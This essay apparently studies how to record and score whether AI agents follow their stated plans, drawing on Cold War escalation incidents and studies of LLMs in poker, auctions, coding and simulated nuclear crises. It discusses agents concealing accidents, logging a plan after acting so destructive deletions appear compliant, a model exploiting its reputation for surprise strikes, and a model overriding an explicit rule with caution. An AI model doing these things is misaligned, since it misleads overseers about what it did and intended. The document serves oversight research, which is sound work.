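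**The shootdown over Cuba.** Earlier that day, Major Rudolf Anderson was photographing Cuba from another U-2. Two Soviet generals feared that he had discovered their missile positions, including nuclear cruise missiles near the American base at Guantanamo. One of them, Leonid Garbuz, later described what happened in an account quoted by the National Security Archive (2008). They tried several times to reach their commander, General Issa Pliyev, but could not find him, and there was no time to reach Moscow. Pliyev had repeatedly asked Moscow for permission to shoot down spy planes and had received no answer. The other general, Stepan Grechko, said they should take responsibility themselves. A missile crew shot the plane down and killed Anderson.

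The generals acted deliberately, but without orders from Moscow. The Americans couldn't know this, and Kennedy called the act an escalation. One adviser argued that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might fire on its own, but a Russian crew at a missile site would not do so by accident. His inference was reasonable given what he knew about Soviet discipline, but he was wrong about Moscow's role.

After a missile shot down a U-2, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Maxwell Taylor, reminded Kennedy that he had agreed days earlier to retaliate immediately in that event, according to the History News Network. Kennedy did not do so. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that he sent the next day's reconnaissance flights without fighter escort and put off deciding how to return fire until he knew whether the attacks continued. A scorer comparing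 plan with action would record a clear departure, but that departure is probably one reason the crisis did not get worse.

That evening the president's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, Robert said that the shootdown had put strong pressure on the president to order return fire. Moscow thus learned where the next threshold was. On 28 October the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, rebuked Pliyev in a *Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV* (code names for the two men) for having been "too hasty". Malinovsky (1962) also ordered Pliyev not to send up fighters, so as to avoid collisions with American planes. But in his report to Khrushchev that morning, the *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev*, he wrote only that the plane had been shot down to keep its photographs from the Americans, and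 left out that nobody in Moscow had given the order.

**The submarine B-59.** Four Soviet submarines were near Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. The Navy's signal for them to surface was to drop small explosive charges. Washington sent the procedure to several governments, including the Soviet foreign ministry, and described the charges as harmless. The submarine commanders said in later interviews that they never received the message (National Security Archive, 2012). They had spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull.

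*Recollections of Vadim Orlov* describes the result from inside B-59, where Orlov led a radio intercept team. The compartments were at 45 to 50 degrees Celsius, the air was close to poisonous and men were fainting. The explosions felt like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. He shouted that the war might already have started and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. He then consulted two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

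Other accounts place the worst moment later. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine and was not aboard, said in a 2012 interview that it came after B-59 surfaced. In his account, American planes flew low over it with searchlights, firing their guns. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for a dive and the torpedo. He could not get down at once because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The National Security Archive (2022) published this account alongside a 1997 talk by Arkhipov, who confirmed the presence of the planes and the captain's shock but avoided the question of the nuclear torpedo and did not mention his part.

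It seems clear that the crew came close to mistaking a signal for an attack. It is much less certain how close the captain came to firing, because the accounts are decades old and disagree about the sequence of events. In RAND's terms, the American action was inadvertently escalatory, because the Navy followed its procedure without knowing how the charges sounded underwater or what weapon the captain had.

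### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was a yearly NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. For the exercise of 2–11 November 1983, NATO changed its message formats and simulated its forces moving from normal readiness through several alert phases, whereas earlier exercises had begun at full alert. NATO meant the exercise as practice and did not intend an attack.

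In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB head Yuri Andropov had already told his officers that their main objective was not to miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. During the exercise, Soviet air forces in Central Europe went on unusually high alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then an American intelligence officer in Europe, later wrote that one air army's alert included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons. He had not responded with an American alert, and in 1989 he asked what might have happened if the Americans had begun to ready their own forces.

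His memo led to a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. After more than 75 interviews, the board said in 1990 that it had "little doubt" the Soviets were genuinely worried. It thought that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or counterattack a NATO strike, and it commended Perroots for avoiding escalation. It also criticised American analysts for assuming that, because they knew the United States would not start a war, Soviet leaders would believe it too. The same assumption drives Jervis's spiral. The National Security Archive (2025) reproduces the board's findings.

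Some historians think the danger is largely a myth. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, finds that Project RYaN, the Soviet intelligence effort that supposedly set off the panic, was far from operational at the time, and that Warsaw Pact observers were calm about the exercise. Other critics complain of an "echo chamber" in which writers keep citing the same thin evidence.

The disagreement is partly about different facts. The heightened alert is well supported, and two senior CIA officials who responded to Perroots also described it. The reason for the alert is harder to establish. Air units may have prepared for war because their commanders expected an attack, or because routine caution required it during a large exercise, and senior leaders may have been calmer than either explanation suggests. Miles's evidence weighs heavily against the claim that the Soviet leadership nearly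 launched a war, but it is weaker evidence that no commander was afraid.

American leaders had the same difficulty at the time. According to his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or faking fear to intimidate him, and that he should ignore their alarm either way. But on 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. The deterrence model would favour ignoring the fear if it was faked, while the spiral model would favour reassuring the Soviets if it was real. The National Security Archive says they were both posturing and afraid, which is plausible but makes the policy choice no easier.

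The evidence can also become harder to check. In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages on the episode, including Perroots's memo, from its official history.

### The missile of March 2022

On 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. India had not meant to fire it, so this is a very clear case of an accidental escalatory step between two nuclear powers.

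Pakistan's military, not India, announced the incident the following evening, saying that it had tracked the object from inside India and that India owed an explanation. On 11 March India's defence ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had led to an accidental firing, which it called deeply regrettable. Pakistan asked why India had not informed it immediately and demanded a joint investigation, which India did not agree to. India's public explanation shifted from equipment to people in August, when the government dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures.

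Pakistan protested but did not fire back. Plausible reasons are that the missile did little damage, no second one followed, and the two armies had kept a ceasefire along their disputed frontier in Kashmir since February 2021. India's admission probably helped close the matter, but Pakistan had already shown restraint for two days before it.

### What a measurer would have to record

The other side most lacks an actor's *private knowledge of its own accident*, and some people on the actor's own side may lack it too. The US Air Force knew that Maultsby was lost well before McNamara did. An AI agent's record should show whether the agent meant the step, whether and when it noticed the accident, and which other parts of the system knew. Otherwise, an agent that conceals an accident looks the same as one that never noticed it.

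The opponent's reading of intent needs to be recorded separately, before anyone knows how the episode ends, because the opponent's next action is a poor guide to that reading. Kennedy held back although he thought the shootdown was an escalation, and Soviet units may have gone on alert without believing that an attack was coming. It is useful to ask the opponent how likely it thinks each explanation is: a mistake, a signal, unauthorised action or a deliberate attack.

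Researchers need *thresholds* from both sides, along with each side's guess about the other's. Without those guesses, they can't tell an inadvertent crossing from a deliberate one. Inferring thresholds in hindsight is unreliable. Historians long assumed that China entered the Korean War because UN forces approached the Yalu River on its border, but RAND notes that later work on Chinese records puts the threshold at the 38th parallel, much further south. A declared threshold is also only a plan, which a side may not follow. Kennedy, for example, abandoned a commitment to retaliate.

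The record of *disclosure* needs to include what a party disclosed, when, whether the message arrived and whether the recipient believed it. The Soviet foreign ministry received the Navy's signalling procedure, but the submarines apparently did not. Khrushchev believed the explanation he received for the Sakhalin flight, but believed it less after the next stray flight.

Experiments in which AI models play out simulated crises can collect all of this as events happen, which no historian could do for B-59.

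### The limits of a few crises

Five incidents can't show how often a misread step leads to disaster. None of these led to nuclear war, but if each had carried a 45 percent chance of it, all five would still have ended peacefully about one time in twenty. This rough calculation assumes the incidents were independent, but three happened on the same day in the same crisis. They are also not a random sample, because writers return to them for how frightening they were. The submarine commanders kept the B-59 incident secret for almost 40 years, so other cases may still be unknown.

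It is also hard to say what prevented escalation. Kennedy waited, Perroots did not recommend an alert, Arkhipov apparently calmed his captain, and the Soviet fighters couldn't reach Maultsby. Some of this was judgement and some was luck. We can't rerun the Cuban missile crisis with Kennedy retaliating and everything else unchanged to see whether his waiting made the difference.

It is also uncertain how well these cases apply to AI agents. The people involved had strong reasons to fear war, and several had time to hesitate. An agent may have neither, or it may be more cautious than a frightened captain in a submarine where the temperature has reached 45°C.

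## Recording a plan that can be checked

A plan an agent writes before acting is useful only if someone can later tell, without much interpretation, whether the agent followed it. This depends on how the researcher asks for the plan, and asking can also change what the agent does.

### Free text or labelled fields

The easiest approach is to let the agent write in free text. This needs no design, works on old logs and lets the agent record doubts that a form has no field for. The drawback is that someone has to work out which sentence is the plan. With labelled fields, such as a line that begins with "DECISION:", the agent has to identify the plan itself.

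Yufeng Wang's poker study, *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured how much the format matters. Wang built a Texas Hold'em simulator in which language models played every seat. Some agents had to reason step by step, state their decision on a labelled line and then send the move to the simulator. Wang used two programs to identify the decision and compare it with the move. One searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match, and the other read only the labelled line.

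| Model | Mismatch, free text | Decision found | Mismatch, labelled line | Decision found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few to measure | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The free-text program did badly because agents discuss moves they then reject. An agent may write that it could call but that raising is stronger. If the program picks out "call" and the agent raises, the program records a false mismatch.

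The two Haiku figures probably don't come from the same texts, because their confidence intervals imply samples of roughly 200 and 1,900 decisions. Gemini's two samples are much closer in size, and its mismatch rate still fell by a factor of twelve, so the main finding holds.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had a similar problem with auction bids. Their program searched for words that signal an intention to bid below an item's value. GPT-5 often mentioned such a bid only to reject it, and the program marked 198 of GPT-5's 558 plans as contradicting the bid that followed. All 198 bids were within 50 cents of the item's value.

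Labels have drawbacks too. DeepSeek left out the labelled line in 38 percent of its responses. If an agent omits the label more often when it is undecided, the remaining responses will make it look more consistent than it is, so reports should give the share of missing labels next to any mismatch rate. A label also forces a single choice on an agent that was hedging. It is probably best to keep both, scoring the labelled line and using the free text as background.

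The low mismatch rates also come from comparing each move with a labelled line written just before it in the same response. They provide little evidence about whether an agent will follow a plan it wrote forty steps earlier. The agents that Oota and colleagues tested departed far more often from their plans, which covered a whole household job.

### What the labelled lines revealed

Wang also wanted to know where wrong decisions came from. In a second experiment, agents wrote four labelled lines before each move: their equity (the estimated chance of winning the hand), the pot odds, a rule and a decision. Pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the pot after the call. With 15 chips in the pot and 10 to call, they are 10/25, or 0.40. The rule was:

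- fold if equity is below the pot odds
- raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds
- otherwise call

The simulator estimated the true equity from 500 random deals and applied nearly the same rule to get a reference action. Haiku chose the reference action in 62.1 percent of the 1,928 decisions where it filled in every line. Wang could classify 653 of Haiku's 731 wrong decisions. He later repeated the exercise with DeepSeek.

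| Source of the wrong decision | Haiku | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Bad inputs: stated equity more than 0.15 from the simulator's estimate | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Rule misapplied: sound inputs, but the decision does not follow from them | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline: the case was close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one case, Haiku misapplied the rule after putting its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. At those odds, the rule required a raise with any equity above 0.217, but Haiku called, citing the hand's marginal strength.

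Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5 percent were more cautious than the rule. The stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, so these were not near misses in arithmetic. Wang then told some agents to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats. The share of decisions with a misapplied rule fell from 13.9 to 6.8 percent, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6 to 68.8 percent. This suggests that Haiku could often compare the numbers, but a vaguer judgement overrode them. The effect is much weaker in DeepSeek, which misapplied the rule in 3.1 percent of all fully labelled decisions, compared with 11.3 percent for Haiku. DeepSeek's errors came mostly from poor estimates of equity.

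The reference policy is a simplification that ignores how much to bet and what the opponents are likely to do. Wang uses it as a fixed yardstick because nobody can compute perfect play for a game of this kind. Wang's claim that the misapplications don't depend on this policy is only partly true. Each one is identified by comparing an agent's decision with the agent's own numbers and rule, but Wang looked for them among the decisions that the policy marked as wrong, so a different policy would change the shares in the table.

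The rule itself may also explain some of the caution, because it often calls for a raise and every possible departure from a raise is more cautious.

A more basic problem is that the prompt dictated the wording of the rule. The "RULE" line shows that the agent copied an instruction, which is weaker evidence that it planned to follow the rule. Haiku wrote "call" on its decision line and then called, so it followed its plan if the plan was its decision, but not if the plan was the rule. A record should therefore state whether each rule comes from the agent or from its instructions.

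### When the error is in the plan

The auction study found even closer agreement between plans and actions, though many of the bids were bad. Three agents bid for an item that was worth a different amount to each, between $0 and $49. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. The best strategy in this kind of auction is to bid what the item is worth to you, because your bid determines whether you win but not what you pay. Each agent wrote a short plan between one pair of tags and its bid between another.

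Zhu and colleagues collected 14,073 plans for this auction from four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most plans named a dollar amount, and in those the average difference between the stated and actual bids was only $0.28 to $0.82. The two also correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the model, but a high correlation is weaker evidence by itself because both bids tend to rise with the item's value.

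The error therefore came mostly from the agent's choice of plan. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense when winners pay their own bid, but here it only adds a risk of losing. In one case, the item was worth $33 to GPT-4o, which guessed that the others would bid $25 to $30, planned to bid $31 and did so. Comparing the plan with the action would not reveal this error, because the two match. The largest errors came from plans that did not relate the bid to the item's value, where bids averaged $4.84 too low.

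Newer models generally made fewer such errors. GPT-5 bid almost perfectly, but Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 145 plans that formally derived the best strategy for the wrong kind of auction, mostly after the researchers reworded the payment rule. Its bids in those cases were $8.81 too low on average.

The study also shows why a record should ask for specific commitments, such as a dollar amount that can be compared directly with the bid. When the researchers told agents to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans with worst-case language rose from 2 to 43 percent, but the bids did not detectably improve. When they spelled out what happens if a bid wins or loses, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.29, but the payment rule came up in the plans no more often than before. Someone who judged the plans by how thoughtful they sounded would have been wrong both times.

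### Audience, timing and content

If other parties are involved, it is best to collect the agent's private and public plans separately. The agent has less reason to tailor a private plan to an audience, and the public plan records what the other parties were relying on. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected both in *When Agents Lie*, using games where agents planned privately, made an announcement and then acted. They caution that even the private plan is generated text, not verified intent.

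A single plan recorded at the start is hard to adjust to fit later events, but it can lose influence as the run continues. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) asked agents doing simulated household chores to list every physical action in order, naming objects and places they had seen. They then compared the model's internal state before each action with and without the plan in its history. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was about a quarter as large at the second action after the plan as at the first. In Qwen3, the difference grew over time. These results suggest that researchers shouldn't assume an early plan keeps the same influence throughout a run, though the drop in Llama doesn't prove that the model had forgotten the plan.

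Asking the agent for a new plan before each step keeps the plan current, but it can hide drift. An agent can follow every one-step plan and still end up far from what it set out to do.

Studies disagree on how often an agent should plan to perform well. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, found that an untrained agent did better when it planned at intervals than when it planned at every step or never. They argue that constant replanning makes behaviour unstable. In *PilotRL* (2025), however, the success rate of an agent in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, dropped by about 15 percent when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. That agent was trained with updates at every step, which may explain the difference. For measurement, a reasonable compromise is to record one plan for the whole job, plus a short entry before any action that is hard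 to undo.

The last choice is whether to record only actions or also their expected effects. A list of actions is short and easy to check, but the agent that trusted the false note about the archive would pass that check. An entry such as "all forty files will be in the archive at the end" would have exposed its mistake.

Expected effects need tolerances. Without them, someone has to decide after the event whether an agent that planned to bid $31 and bid $31.20 departed from its plan. In the poker study, Wang chose the 0.15 margin for a bad input, and a narrower margin would have moved some of Haiku's errors into that category. It is better to set such margins before anyone sees the results.

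### A model record

A record for the archive job might look like this. The harness fills in the first two fields, and the agent fills in the rest.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1 |
| Time logged | 09:14:07. The harness blocks all commands that change files until it has stored this record. |
| Audience | Private. The owner sees a separate announcement. |
| Beliefs, with sources | Forty old files are in the folder and none are in the archive (both folders listed at 09:13:52). |
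| Rules, with sources | Delete nothing before checking its copy (owner's instruction). |
| Steps | 1. Copy all forty files. 2. Compare each copy with its original. 3. Delete the originals whose copies match. |
| Expected effects | After step 1, the archive holds forty more files. After step 2, there are forty matches. After step 3, the old folder is empty. |
| Tolerances | Any copying order, up to two retries per file and any number of commands that only read. No deletion without a matching copy. |
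| Others' expected responses | The agent that manages the archive's size will do nothing, because there is enough space. |
| Confidence | 95 percent that all forty files will be intact in the archive at the end. |
| Stopping condition | If a copy fails three times, stop and ask the owner. |

The belief field shows whether the agent trusted a false note, and the named source shows where to look for the error. The tolerances keep harmless extras, such as listing a folder twice, from counting as departures. The field for others' responses records the kind of expectation that historians of the U-2 flights had to guess at. Over many runs, the confidence figure shows whether the agent's expectations are reliable, though it is of little use for judging a single run.

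Agents need to be able to change their plans, so the record also needs a rule for revisions:

1. The harness keeps every version, and the agent cannot edit or delete an old one.
2. A new version states what has changed, which observation prompted the change and which steps the agent has already taken.
3. A new version applies only to commands that the agent sends after the harness has logged it.
4. The scorer compares each command with the version in force when the agent sent it, and compares the whole run with version 1.

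Suppose the archive fills up at 09:16 after thirty files. The agent logs version 2 of its plan, which is to check and delete only those thirty, leave the other ten in place and tell the owner. Its deletions then match version 2 and differ from version 1 for a stated reason. If the agent instead deleted all forty originals at 09:17 and logged a plan to do so at 09:18, the new version would not count because it was logged after the deletions. A scorer who kept only the latest plan would find that the deletions fully matched it in both cases.

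### Whether asking for a plan changes the behaviour

Having to write "delete nothing before checking its copy" may make an agent more likely to check, in which case the record changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Wang acknowledges that the four labelled lines may have affected the poker agents in this way.

A *no-plan control* tests whether asking for a plan changes what an agent does. The same agent does the same tasks with the same tools, but nobody asks it for a plan. These runs can't show a gap because there is no stated plan, but their actions and outcomes can be compared with those from runs that have one. Suppose agents check the copies in 45 of 50 runs when asked for a plan and in 30 of 50 when not asked. The request has then made them more careful, and the results from runs with a plan would be too favourable to agents that work without one.

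In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested a model as a coding agent on 500 real software problems. In Claude Code, a coding harness, it solved 42.8 percent without a planning step and 48.2 percent when it had to write a plan first. The gain was less than two percentage points in two other harnesses. A version of the model trained only on examples of planning did slightly worse with a written plan (53.2 percent) than without one (53.8 percent). The planning step in Claude Code also gave the model up to 500 extra turns to explore the code, which may explain some of the gain there. A request for a plan that is meant only for measurement should not give the agent extra turns to explore.

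The poker study also contains a rough control. Haiku agents that sent only a move matched the reference in 53.1 percent of decisions, compared with 61.0 percent for those that reasoned and stated a decision first. For the other two models, the difference was about one percentage point or less. The auction study has no such control, since every bid came with a plan. It does show that the wording of a request matters, because asking agents to predict what their opponents would do raised the average bidding error from $3.16 to $3.93. The field for others' expected responses in the model record could have a similar effect, so researchers should test it separately.

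An agent can follow its plan and still act much as it would have without one, if the plan matches what it usually does. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents customer-service tasks in which they could look up two records in either order. One model looked up record A first in 84.9 percent of cases with no plan, 90.9 percent with a plan that put A first, and 0.3 percent with a plan that put record B first. The model followed whichever plan it was given, but removing the A-first plan changed little because it usually started with A anyway. Comparison with a no-plan control therefore shows whether a plan changed behaviour, but is weak evidence of how strongly the agent would follow a different plan.

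Researchers supplied the plans in that experiment and in *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 21,120 coding runs. Without the standard plan in their instructions, the agents in the 2026 study still followed much of it, presumably because of their training, but solved fewer problems. Reminding agents of the plan every five steps improved both compliance and success. This matters for the model record too, because a plan that stays in the agent's view may act as a reminder.

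Asking the agent for a plan also adds text to its input, which could affect its behavior whatever the plan says. Mehta and Datta recommend controls with filler of the same length and with shuffled plans. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) used a shuffled plan in retail tasks and found that success was 7.2 percentage points higher with the real plan, with a 90 percent interval from 1.2 to 13.4. The plan's content, not just its presence, seems to have mattered in that experiment.

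All these comparisons need repeated runs. Li and colleagues found that agents with identical inputs behaved differently in up to 18 percent of pairs, so one run with a plan and one without could easily differ by chance. The inputs also have to match in detail. When the researchers reversed the order of a list of accounts, the share choosing a given record changed by 63 to 98 percentage points among agents without a plan.

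If the control shows a difference, the measurements still apply to agents that routinely write plans, such as coding tools with a built-in planning phase. For agents that normally work without a written plan, the researcher can shorten the record until the difference disappears, or report the size of the difference alongside the gap between plan and action.

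## Scoring how far a run departs from its plan

Once a plan is on record, a scorer can measure how far the run departed from it. The method depends on what the plan contains, and a bad run can score well under each method described here. If the plan includes a quantity, such as a bid, the scorer can subtract the planned value from the actual one. If it lists steps, the scorer needs a rule for matching them to actions. If it includes expected effects, the scorer has to compare them with the state of the environment after the run.

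### Levels and gaps

Suppose an agent states on turn *t* that it will act at level $s_t$ and then acts at level $a_t$. The gap is $g_t = a_t - s_t$. Over *n* turns, a scorer can summarise the gaps in three ways:

$$\text{match rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|g_t| \le \tau\,\big]$$

$$\text{mean signed gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} g_t \qquad\quad \text{mean absolute gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} |g_t|$$

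The match rate is the share of turns on which the gap stays within a tolerance τ. It counts a small miss the same as a large one. The mean signed gap shows whether the agent tends to do more or less than it said, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The mean absolute gap prevents this cancellation but doesn't show direction, and one huge gap can dominate it.

Overshoots and undershoots can cancel in practice, making a mean signed gap misleading. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models led rival nuclear powers through simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced a level of action, then chose that level or a different one. Gemini 3 Flash came within 50 points of its announcement only 50 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. But Gemini's mean signed gap was +14 and Claude's was +27, which makes Gemini look more reliable, because it overshot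 and undershot about equally often and its misses largely cancelled.

### Three turns of a simulated crisis

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini as a deadline approached. The table shows what GPT-5.2 announced on turns 17 to 19, what the game logged, and what GPT-5.2 had chosen.

| | Turn 17 | Turn 18 | Turn 19 | Mean signed gap | Mean absolute gap | Matches within 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
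| Announced | 175 | 350 | 725 | | | |
| Logged | 175 | 80 | 1000 | +2 | 182 | 1 of 3 |
| Chosen | 175 | 80 | 725 | −90 | 90 | 2 of 3 |

On the logged levels, the gaps are 0, −270 and +275. The two large gaps nearly cancel, so the mean signed gap of about +2 greatly understates how far the run departed from what GPT-5.2 announced. The mean absolute gap is 545/3, or about 182. On turn 18, the model threatened nuclear use but then carried out a conventional assault, and on turn 19 the game logged an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

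But GPT-5.2 chose 725, a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, exactly as it had announced. The simulation sometimes replaces a chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and it raised this one to 1000. If we score only its choices, GPT-5.2 departed from its announced plan once in the three turns, when it chose a milder action than it had threatened.

Payne's main text explains that the model chose 725 and an accident raised the action to 1000. Two footnotes also give 725 as the choice, but three others say that the model "chose" 1000. The rules of the game support the main text, because an accident can raise an action by up to three rungs of the ladder, and 1000 is three rungs above 725.

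If the accident is excluded, there is no evidence that GPT-5.2 went beyond its announcement on turn 19. This affects how to read the three turns, which Payne presents as a model exploiting its reputation for not following through to strike by surprise. The jump from 80 to 725 was still abrupt.

A scorer should therefore keep both rows, using the chosen action to judge whether the agent kept its word and the executed action to understand what its opponent had to respond to. The distinction also matters for averages, since 86 percent of the matches included at least one accident.

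The uneven spacing of the scale also causes problems. Options on this ladder are 10 points apart in much of the conventional range and up to 150 apart in the nuclear range, so a tolerance of 50 is loose at the bottom and strict at the top. A model that announces limited sanctions (20) and then orders artillery exchanges and air strikes (60) gets a match. A model that announces the forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) and then carries out a test explosion (250) does not, even though the two options are adjacent. Announcing a final warning (950) and then launching a full nuclear attack (1000) gives a gap of exactly 50, which the paper's definitions count as both a match and an escalation.

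Counting rungs instead of points changes the logged gaps to 0, −6 and +3, so the mean signed gap goes from positive to −1. Rungs may be the better unit here, because the models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, not the numbers. But counting rungs treats the step from a final warning to nuclear war as equal to the step from a formal protest to recalling an ambassador. Publishing the raw pairs of announced and chosen levels is safest, because readers can then try another scale.

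### Steps and their order

Many plans have no levels to subtract. For a plan with *m* steps, of which the agent completes *c*, the simplest score is *plan adherence*:

$$A = \frac{c}{m}$$

Suppose the agent archiving forty files plans to copy them, compare the copies with the originals, and then delete the originals. Instead, it copies, deletes, and then compares. Its adherence is still 3/3, although the comparison came too late to prevent data loss. Adherence also gives every step the same weight, so skipping the comparison lowers the score by the same amount as skipping a step that is harmless to skip.

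*Plan-order faithfulness* detects the late comparison. In the strict form, a run passes only if all the planned steps occur in the planned order. Liu and colleagues use a graded form for coding agents. They take the largest set of steps whose first appearances are in the planned order and divide its size by *m*. In the archive run, the agent compared only after deleting, so the largest such set has two of the three steps (copying and either comparing or deleting), and the score is 2/3.

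Liu and colleagues combine this order score with two others. Their standard plan for fixing a bug has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with new tests. *Phase compliance* is the share of these phases that occur at all. *Phase fidelity* falls when the agent does other kinds of things, and equals the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned and unplanned phases together. The overall score is the geometric mean:

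$$PC = (\text{phase compliance} \times \text{order compliance} \times \text{phase fidelity})^{1/3}$$

One of their example runs starts by reproducing the bug and then navigates. All four phases occur and three are in order, so the score is $(1 \times 0.75 \times 1)^{1/3}$, or 0.91. Another run navigates, patches and submits without any testing. Half the phases are missing, which also lowers the order score, so the result is $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3}$, or 0.63.

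Suppose another agent does the same but also runs the project's existing tests before submitting, which is better engineering. The score counts only new tests as validation and existing tests as an unplanned phase, so fidelity drops to 4/5 and the overall score to 0.58, lower than for the agent that tested nothing. The case is realistic, because on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding problems, Liu and colleagues found that agents gave up early on reproducing the bug and validated their patches with existing tests. Average compliance there was 13 percent lower, and some of that drop may reflect how the score treats existing tests.

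### Expected and actual effects

An agent can carry out every step in order and still be wrong about what the steps will do. To measure this, a scorer can list every item that the plan mentions or the run changed. The *effect distance* is then the share of those items whose final state differs from the expected one:

$$D = \frac{\text{items not in their expected state}}{\text{all items mentioned or changed}}$$

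If the plan does not mention an item, the item's expected state is its starting state. The agent that trusted a false note and lost ten of the forty files has an adherence of 1 and an effect distance of 10/40, or 0.25. If it had also overwritten ten files belonging to another project, the distance would be 20/50, or 0.40. A scorer who checked only the effects named in the plan would miss the ten overwritten files.

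Effect distance does not distinguish between causes, and is 0.25 for all seven of the archive failures described at the start. It also does not account for value, so an irreplaceable contract counts as much as a temporary file. Finally, it depends on what the agent predicted, and a vague prediction such as "the folder will be tidier" is almost impossible to get wrong.

### How often agents keep to their plans

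The largest comparison of agents' own plans with their actions is the study by Oota and colleagues, whose modestly reliable checker was described earlier. Besides the household tasks already discussed, they tested agents on two sets of web tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The three models, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, were free to depart from the plans they wrote.

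The rule-based checker matches planned steps to actions by their purpose and target. It does not check whether an action succeeded, so an agent that tries to open a locked drawer still counts as having performed the step. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, as a range across the three models.

| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
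| ALFWorld (household) | 21.5–27.4 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0 |
| Mind2Web (web) | 28.2–44.6 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 4.2–11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (code) | 12.1–25.4 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 0–3.6 |
| WebArena (web) | 42.2–67.9 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 5.4–32.5 |

The paper is inconsistent about some of these figures. Its abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for three of the benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1 percent on SWE-bench. Its text attributes WebArena's high rates to short plans of 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but the detailed results list 5.1 to 6.7 steps, about as many as for the other benchmarks. If the detailed results are right, something other than length made those plans easier to follow.

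Longer plans fail more often in every row, partly because an all-or-nothing test gets harder with every added step. If an agent follows each step with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others, it will follow a whole plan of 4.5 steps about 37 percent of the time and one of 6.5 steps about 23 percent of the time. DeepSeek's results on the household tasks are close to this, at 36.7 percent for plans of 4–5 steps and 21.4 percent for plans of 6–7. DeepSeek may have followed each step of the longer plans just as reliably as each step of the shorter ones.

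This doesn't explain Gemma's results. Gemma kept to 49.6 percent of its plans with 4–5 steps, which would predict about 36 percent for plans with 6–7 steps, but it kept to only 4.8 percent of those. Either Gemma loses track of longer plans or it writes them for harder tasks, and the pass rates alone don't show which. A report of plan-order faithfulness should therefore include plan length, and preferably a per-step score.

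### Bad plans and plans not followed

A low success rate could mean that the agents planned badly or that they ignored good plans. Oota and colleagues tried to separate the two by building software that enforces a plan, in four versions:

- *Predefined*: the agent follows a fixed list of steps with no revisions.
- *Sequential*: it carries out one step at a time and may revise the rest.
- *Hierarchical*: it splits the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers.
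- *Search*: it writes up to four alternative plans, tries each from a fresh start, and has a language model pick the best attempt.

Normally the agent declares which type of plan suits the task. Under *forced dispatch*, the researchers ignore that declaration and run all four types on every task. Let $m_{i,p}$ be 1 if type *p* solves task *i*, and 0 otherwise. With *N* tasks, the success rate of always using one type is

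$$S(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_{i,p}$$

and the success rate of the agent's own choices $\pi(i)$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_{i,\pi(i)}$$

The second figure comes from results already in the table, so it needs no new runs. The software guarantees that the run has the declared structure, so if the agent's own choices do worse than the best single type, the agent chose badly. If the structure is not enforced and the checker finds steps missing or out of order, the agent did not follow its plan.

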